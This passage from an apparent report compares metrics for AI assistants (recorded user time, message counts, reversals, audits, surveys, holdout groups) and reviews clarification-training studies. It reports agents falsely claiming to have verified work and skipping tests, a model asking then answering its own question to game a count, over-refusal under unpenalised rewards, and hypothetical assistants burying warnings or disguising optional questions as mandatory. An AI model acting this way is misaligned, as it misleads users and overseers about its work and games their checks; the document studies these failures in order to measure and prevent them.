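In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 33 people with programming experience fix software problems with one of three coding agents. Participants complained that one agent sometimes claimed to have solved a problem without properly checking. Another claimed to have verified its work when the tests couldn't run, and skipped tests that would have shown whether its changes had broken something. Sun and colleagues hadn't rewarded either agent for speed, so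 a time metric can't explain the poor checking, but a reward for finishing early would presumably make it more common.

An assistant gains by packing questions together under the limits that Zhang and colleagues tested, because those limits count messages. Their user-attention cost discourages this a little, since the judge also rates whether a message asks for only one thing. But three separate questions at 1.4 units each add up to 4.2 units, while a single message with all three would come to 1.8 if the judge gave it 8 out of 20 for readability and 8 out of 10 for value. Combining questions sometimes helps the user, since the traveller would surely rather get two questions at 2:03 than one at 2:03 and another at 2:20. It becomes a problem when the message is so crowded that she answers only half of it. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarification, tracks how often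 a question fails to target anything that would distinguish between the user's possible intentions. A high rate usually means that the questions are vague or mix several issues.

An assistant could reduce its interruption count by burying a warning. For example, it might notice that a traveller's bag is missing from her new ticket, but mention this in the ninth line of an evening summary instead of sending a message. She then finds out at the airport. This counts as one fewer interruption, and a careless evaluator might not record a miss, because the assistant did technically tell her.

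Refusing slow tasks, like failing at them, improves any average time that leaves those tasks out. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found a similar effect when training a model on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for refusing answerable questions, the model refused far more of them, and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. The experiment rewarded correct answers, not speed, but a time score that ignores refusals also leaves them unpenalized.

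### Charging for questions in training

Silent guessing is the shortcut with the most direct evidence. Besides the user study, Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, to find the parts of a program that needed changing. They cut the agent's instructions from an average of 194 words to 11 and gave the full version to a simulated user. The agent lost 0.1 points for a question that the user couldn't answer from the full instructions, and 0.5 points for one that would have meant extra work, such as reading code. It lost nothing for easy questions and gained 0.05 points if it asked only those.

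The table shows how penalties and bonuses changed the agent's questions in preliminary experiments.

| Training reward | Questions | Good questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 2.26 |
| Penalty | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Penalty and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The penalty removed 96% of the poor questions, but also 70% of the good ones. The agent probably couldn't tell which questions would lose it points, so it asked fewer overall. It is less clear whether users lost anything, because a question can be easy to answer without being necessary, and the agent may have dropped some that it didn't need.

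That comparison counted only questions, but success didn't noticeably suffer in the main experiments. Sun and colleagues trained one agent with the full reward, which also covered users' preferences about how the agent should ask. Its score on vague instructions rose from 38.6 to 56.3 out of 100, while an agent they rewarded for success alone scored 56.8. On web research, the agent trained with the full reward scored slightly higher (26.6 against 25.5).

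The penalty was selective, though, because a well-chosen question cost nothing. A company that trains on recorded time charges for every question. Berant, Chen and colleagues came closer to this in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025). They told their model the price of a question and rewarded it with:

accuracy − price × number of questions − price per word × length of the answer

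Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100. On general-knowledge questions, many of them ambiguous, the trained model asked for clarification in 55% of conversations when asking carried no penalty, 43% when the penalty was 2 points and 18% when it was 20 points.

A clarifying question can be worth asking even if it improves accuracy by less than 20 points. On ambiguous queries about financial reports, the untrained model scored 52 when it had to answer directly and 63 when it had to ask first. A model that maximizes its reward will therefore ask when the penalty for asking is 2 points but guess when it is 20, giving up about 10 points of accuracy. The mistake would lie with whoever set the penalty, since the model would be doing what it was rewarded for. Averaged over all the penalties, the trained model scored 66 on these queries and asked in only 43% of conversations, so a sensible range of penalties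 did not reduce accuracy overall.

Stating a penalty for questions without training the model was less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, asked questions in 24% of conversations when there was no penalty and in 50% at the highest penalty.

### When only the right answer counts

Training can encourage guessing even when it doesn't penalise clarifying questions. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, studied models trained on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, asking a clarifying question earns nothing, while a guess might earn the reward. After this training, the models more often tried to answer vague instructions directly. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) likewise argues that rewarding only final accuracy reinforces premature answers.

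In conversations where the user supplied the details of a problem bit by bit, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy still rose from 35.4% to 47.2%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its better maths. A company that tracked only accuracy would have missed that the model was guessing more often. When Wang and colleagues also rewarded the model for not answering problems with missing conditions, accuracy reached 55.4%. The model could game that reward too by refusing to answer, because a flat refusal earns as much as a good question.

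Li, Wu and Meng separated the effects of several rewards in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026). They trained a small model on the same kind of financial queries that Berant and colleagues used. One added reward measured how much the user's reply helped, by checking whether it made the right answer more likely according to a fixed copy of the model. The other gave 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous query and subtracted 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous query or for asking about a clear one.

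| Reward | Asked when the query was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 |
| With reward for helpful replies | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 |
| With reward for asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 |
| With both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 |

Rewarding only the final answer taught the model very little about when to ask. It didn't suppress the model's questions, because the model never asked any before this training. Using both rewards improved the answers but also led to many needless questions. About 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so 100 queries would bring about 14 needed questions and 22 needless ones. Compared with training on the answer alone, the model would ask roughly three more questions for each point gained. If a question takes a minute of the user's time and a wrong answer takes 30, the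 extra questions are easily worth it.

Li and colleagues also found an unexpected shortcut. The model sometimes asked a question and then answered it itself in the same message. A simple count would include this as a clarifying question, although the user had no chance to reply.

Sun and colleagues saw the opposite problem when they left out the part of the reward that concerned questions. Their agent asked more and more questions that were hard for the user to answer, and relied on the user instead of doing the work. The results probably differ because their agent could continue after asking a question, so asking might help it earn the reward, whereas in ordinary maths training a question counts as a wrong answer.

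Several results also show that fewer questions or shorter conversations needn't mean worse work. *SpeakRL* (2025) taught a model to ask when something was unclear, and the model succeeded more often while having shorter dialogues. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. In *Abstain-R1*, doubling the penalty for needless refusals made them rarer, and the model remained good at recognising unanswerable questions.

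Penalties cut the number of questions, including good ones, but these experiments don't show that success on vague tasks fell as a result. Those that measured success either penalized only poor questions or also rewarded accuracy. None of the experiments trained a model on recorded time alone, without counting errors, which is the case that would produce B.

### Counting errors and reversals

A guardrail metric is a second measure that must not get worse while the company improves the main one. For A and B, the natural choice is the error rate. Since the company doesn't see most errors, it could count reversals instead, such as cancelled bookings or restored files.

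Suppose users reverse 5% of results with either version because they change their minds, and a fifth of B's errors also lead to a reversal. B's reversal rate is then 7%. The company would need about 2,200 tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is easy for a large company and hard for a small one.

If the company converts the extra reversals into time, B's average rises by only 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 minutes, to 10.6, and B still wins. If it instead refuses to release any version that raises the reversal rate, it rejects B. As long as most errors stay hidden, a guardrail therefore works better as a condition for release than as time added to the average.

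Sun and colleagues build a similar check into their measure of user effort. If the agent gets a vague task wrong without asking any questions, they class the session as high-effort, because the user will have to find and correct the error. A version like B would fail this check in a tenth of its sessions. The check works in a test where the researchers know the right answer, but a company usually doesn't know it.

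Companies can also get around guardrails. Reversals fall if cancelling becomes harder or if users stop checking. Guardrails can also miss a series of small changes. If each of ten releases raises the error rate by half a percentage point, too little to detect in a short test, the total increase is five points.

### Weighing misses by the harm they do

Ask-F1, the score that Elfeki and colleagues use for clarifying questions, treats failing to ask about a preference the same as failing to check before a deletion. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared folder without saying how to name the files, how to sort them, which language to use for the headings, or whether to delete old contracts. One agent asks about the first three and deletes the contracts without asking, while another asks only about the contracts and guesses the rest.

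| | Asks about three preferences | Asks about the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 75% | 25% |
| Ask-F1 | 86% | 40% |
| Minutes of repair if every guess is wrong | 960 | 6 |

The last row assumes that correcting a wrong preference takes 2 minutes and restoring the contracts takes two working days. Equal weights make more sense in HiL-Bench, where every gap is serious enough to make the agent fail the task, but most everyday requests mix trivial gaps with serious ones.

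If the company weights each miss by the minutes lost to it, the second agent resolves 99% of the harm and the first less than 1%. The weights also correct the comparison of A and B, since in 100 tasks B's ten misses take up 300 minutes and A's questions take up 100. But the weights don't help the company find B's misses.

They also need estimates of harm, which a company can skew upward or downward. Recorded repair times help with this, but rare accidents leave few records. The company should therefore at least set the weights before it knows which version they favour.

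### Leaving confirmations out of the count

A company could extend Zhang and colleagues' exemption for mandatory confirmations to any action that the user can't undo. This would protect the most important check-ins but do less to discourage ordinary guesses. Suppose 10 of every 100 tasks involve an irreversible action, and 2 of B's 10 errors happen there. If B must ask for confirmation each time and users catch both errors, its recorded time rises to 10.1 minutes and its true average falls from 13 to 12.5. B is still slower than A because eight errors remain. The exemption saves much more time if the irreversible errors are the ones that waste the most time, as they often will be, and much less if users approve without reading, as most of Anthropic's testers seem to have done.

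The weak point is deciding which messages belong in the exempt group. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to sort the messages, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. That is accurate enough for research, but an agent trained against the classifier might learn to word optional questions so that they pass as mandatory. A company could also cheat in the other direction by calling a purchase reversible because a refund is possible in principle.

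### Auditing what the assistant decided by itself

Auditors look for errors that nobody has reported. The company draws a random sample of finished tasks, and the auditors list the decisions the assistant made without asking the user. They then find out whether the user would have decided differently.

This catches B quickly. About 30 of 300 audited tasks would contain an error, which puts the true rate between roughly 7% and 14%. At 30 minutes per error, B's average is between 12 and 14 minutes, worse than A's 11 even at the low end. If each audit takes 15 minutes, all 300 take 75 hours. Strangers would also be reading users' requests, so the company should ask users for permission.

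Auditors have to check an assistant's decisions as well as its final result. Huang and colleagues measured both on a benchmark of requests with missing information. Their trained agent gave the right answer in 48% of tasks but settled every missing point in only 35%, so in at least 13% of tasks it was right without settling everything, perhaps because it guessed well. A larger model gave more right answers than a medium-sized one but settled every point less often. A lucky guess does no harm in that task, but the habit of guessing may produce errors for the next user.

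Huang and colleagues' paired runs would also show that A's question is worth asking, but the runs require a simulated user, while an audit works on real tasks.

An assistant that writes its own list of decisions could leave some out, intentionally or not. The participants who caught agents falsely claiming that work had been verified had good reason not to rely on such reports. Auditors should therefore work from the log of what the assistant did. The company should also keep the auditors' verdicts out of the training data, at least for the tests it uses to decide whether to release a model. Otherwise a model might learn to make the kinds of errors that auditors tend to overlook.

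### Asking users a week later

Some errors become obvious with time, like the traveller's missing bag. Suppose users notice half of B's errors within a week, and the company then surveys users of both versions. About 5% of B's users would report a problem. That would add 1.5 minutes to B's recorded time, for a total of 11.5, and reverse the ranking. A survey on the same day would find almost none of these errors, because users wouldn't have noticed them yet.

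If 5% of users have a problem and they are twice as likely as other users to answer a survey, the survey will show a rate of about 9.5%. Surveys also interrupt people, so the company should send them rarely and count the time spent answering in the user's total. And surveys can't reveal errors that a user never discovers, or that a colleague has to deal with.

The company can word survey questions to make itself look good. In Zheng and colleagues' study, participants were more satisfied after answering questions, even though they accepted more faulty answers. A friendly tone has less influence on answers to "Have you had to change or redo anything?" than on answers to "How satisfied were you?" Timing also matters, so a survey about a flight should arrive after the flight.

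### Keeping some users on the old version

A company can also leave a random group of users on version A for several months while everyone else gets B. This helps detect harm that builds up slowly or that nobody thought to measure in advance. It also helps catch small changes that each pass a short test but can add up to harm, because each new version is compared with the same old one.

The company has to compare the total time per user, however, and not the average per task. Suppose users fix B's errors with B's help, and each 30-minute repair appears in the log as three new tasks of 10 minutes. For every 100 original tasks, the records would then show:

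| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the log | 100 | 130 |
| Total minutes | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| Average minutes per task | 11 | 10 |

B still looks faster by average time, and the repairs look like a 30% increase in the work people bring to it. Only the total time shows that B's users spend longer getting the same things done.

People may bring more tasks to an assistant they like, so a higher total doesn't prove harm. The company would have to find out how many of the additional tasks are repairs, for example by auditing a sample. Repairs made outside the product don't appear in either group's log. The comparison also becomes unreliable if unhappy users leave and the company drops them from the data.

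Keeping a group of users on the old version also has drawbacks. If the new version is better, those users go without it for months, and running an old model alongside a new one costs money. A company that doesn't want bad news can end the comparison after two weeks, before most errors surface, or make the group too small for the test to detect a difference. The company should publish the test's length and size before starting it.

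### Engagement metrics are gameable too

A defender of engagement metrics could point out that these checks take a lot of work, and that message counts at least don't reward an assistant for saying less. A company has to choose between imperfect measures, and so far measuring time doesn't look clearly better than counting messages.

In the example, a message count does rank A above B. A's users send two messages per task, a request and an answer. B's users send one, plus perhaps three more whenever an error surfaces, for an average of 1.3. But if a version D asked four questions per task, three of them pointless, its users would send five messages and spend 14 minutes. D would rank first by message count, although it takes longer than both A and B.

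If the company discovered every error, B's recorded time would be 13 minutes, and time would rank the three versions correctly. Better records wouldn't fix the message count, which is already exact and still wrongly ranks D first. This is a good reason to prefer time for errands, even though it takes more effort to measure.

Time still needs to be used with checks. An assistant that pads its conversations annoys people, who can complain or leave, but B's users don't know anything is wrong until later, and some never connect the problem with the assistant. A company that relied on recorded time would choose wrongly if it couldn't find out about at least a third of B's errors.

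Engagement metrics may still be useful as an additional warning. Users who keep finding errors in their bookings will probably stop coming back, so a company should find out why if return visits drop after a release. A rise is much weaker evidence that the release helped users, since OpenAI's flattering update also raised return visits. If an audit finds more errors, the company shouldn't discount them because return visits went up.
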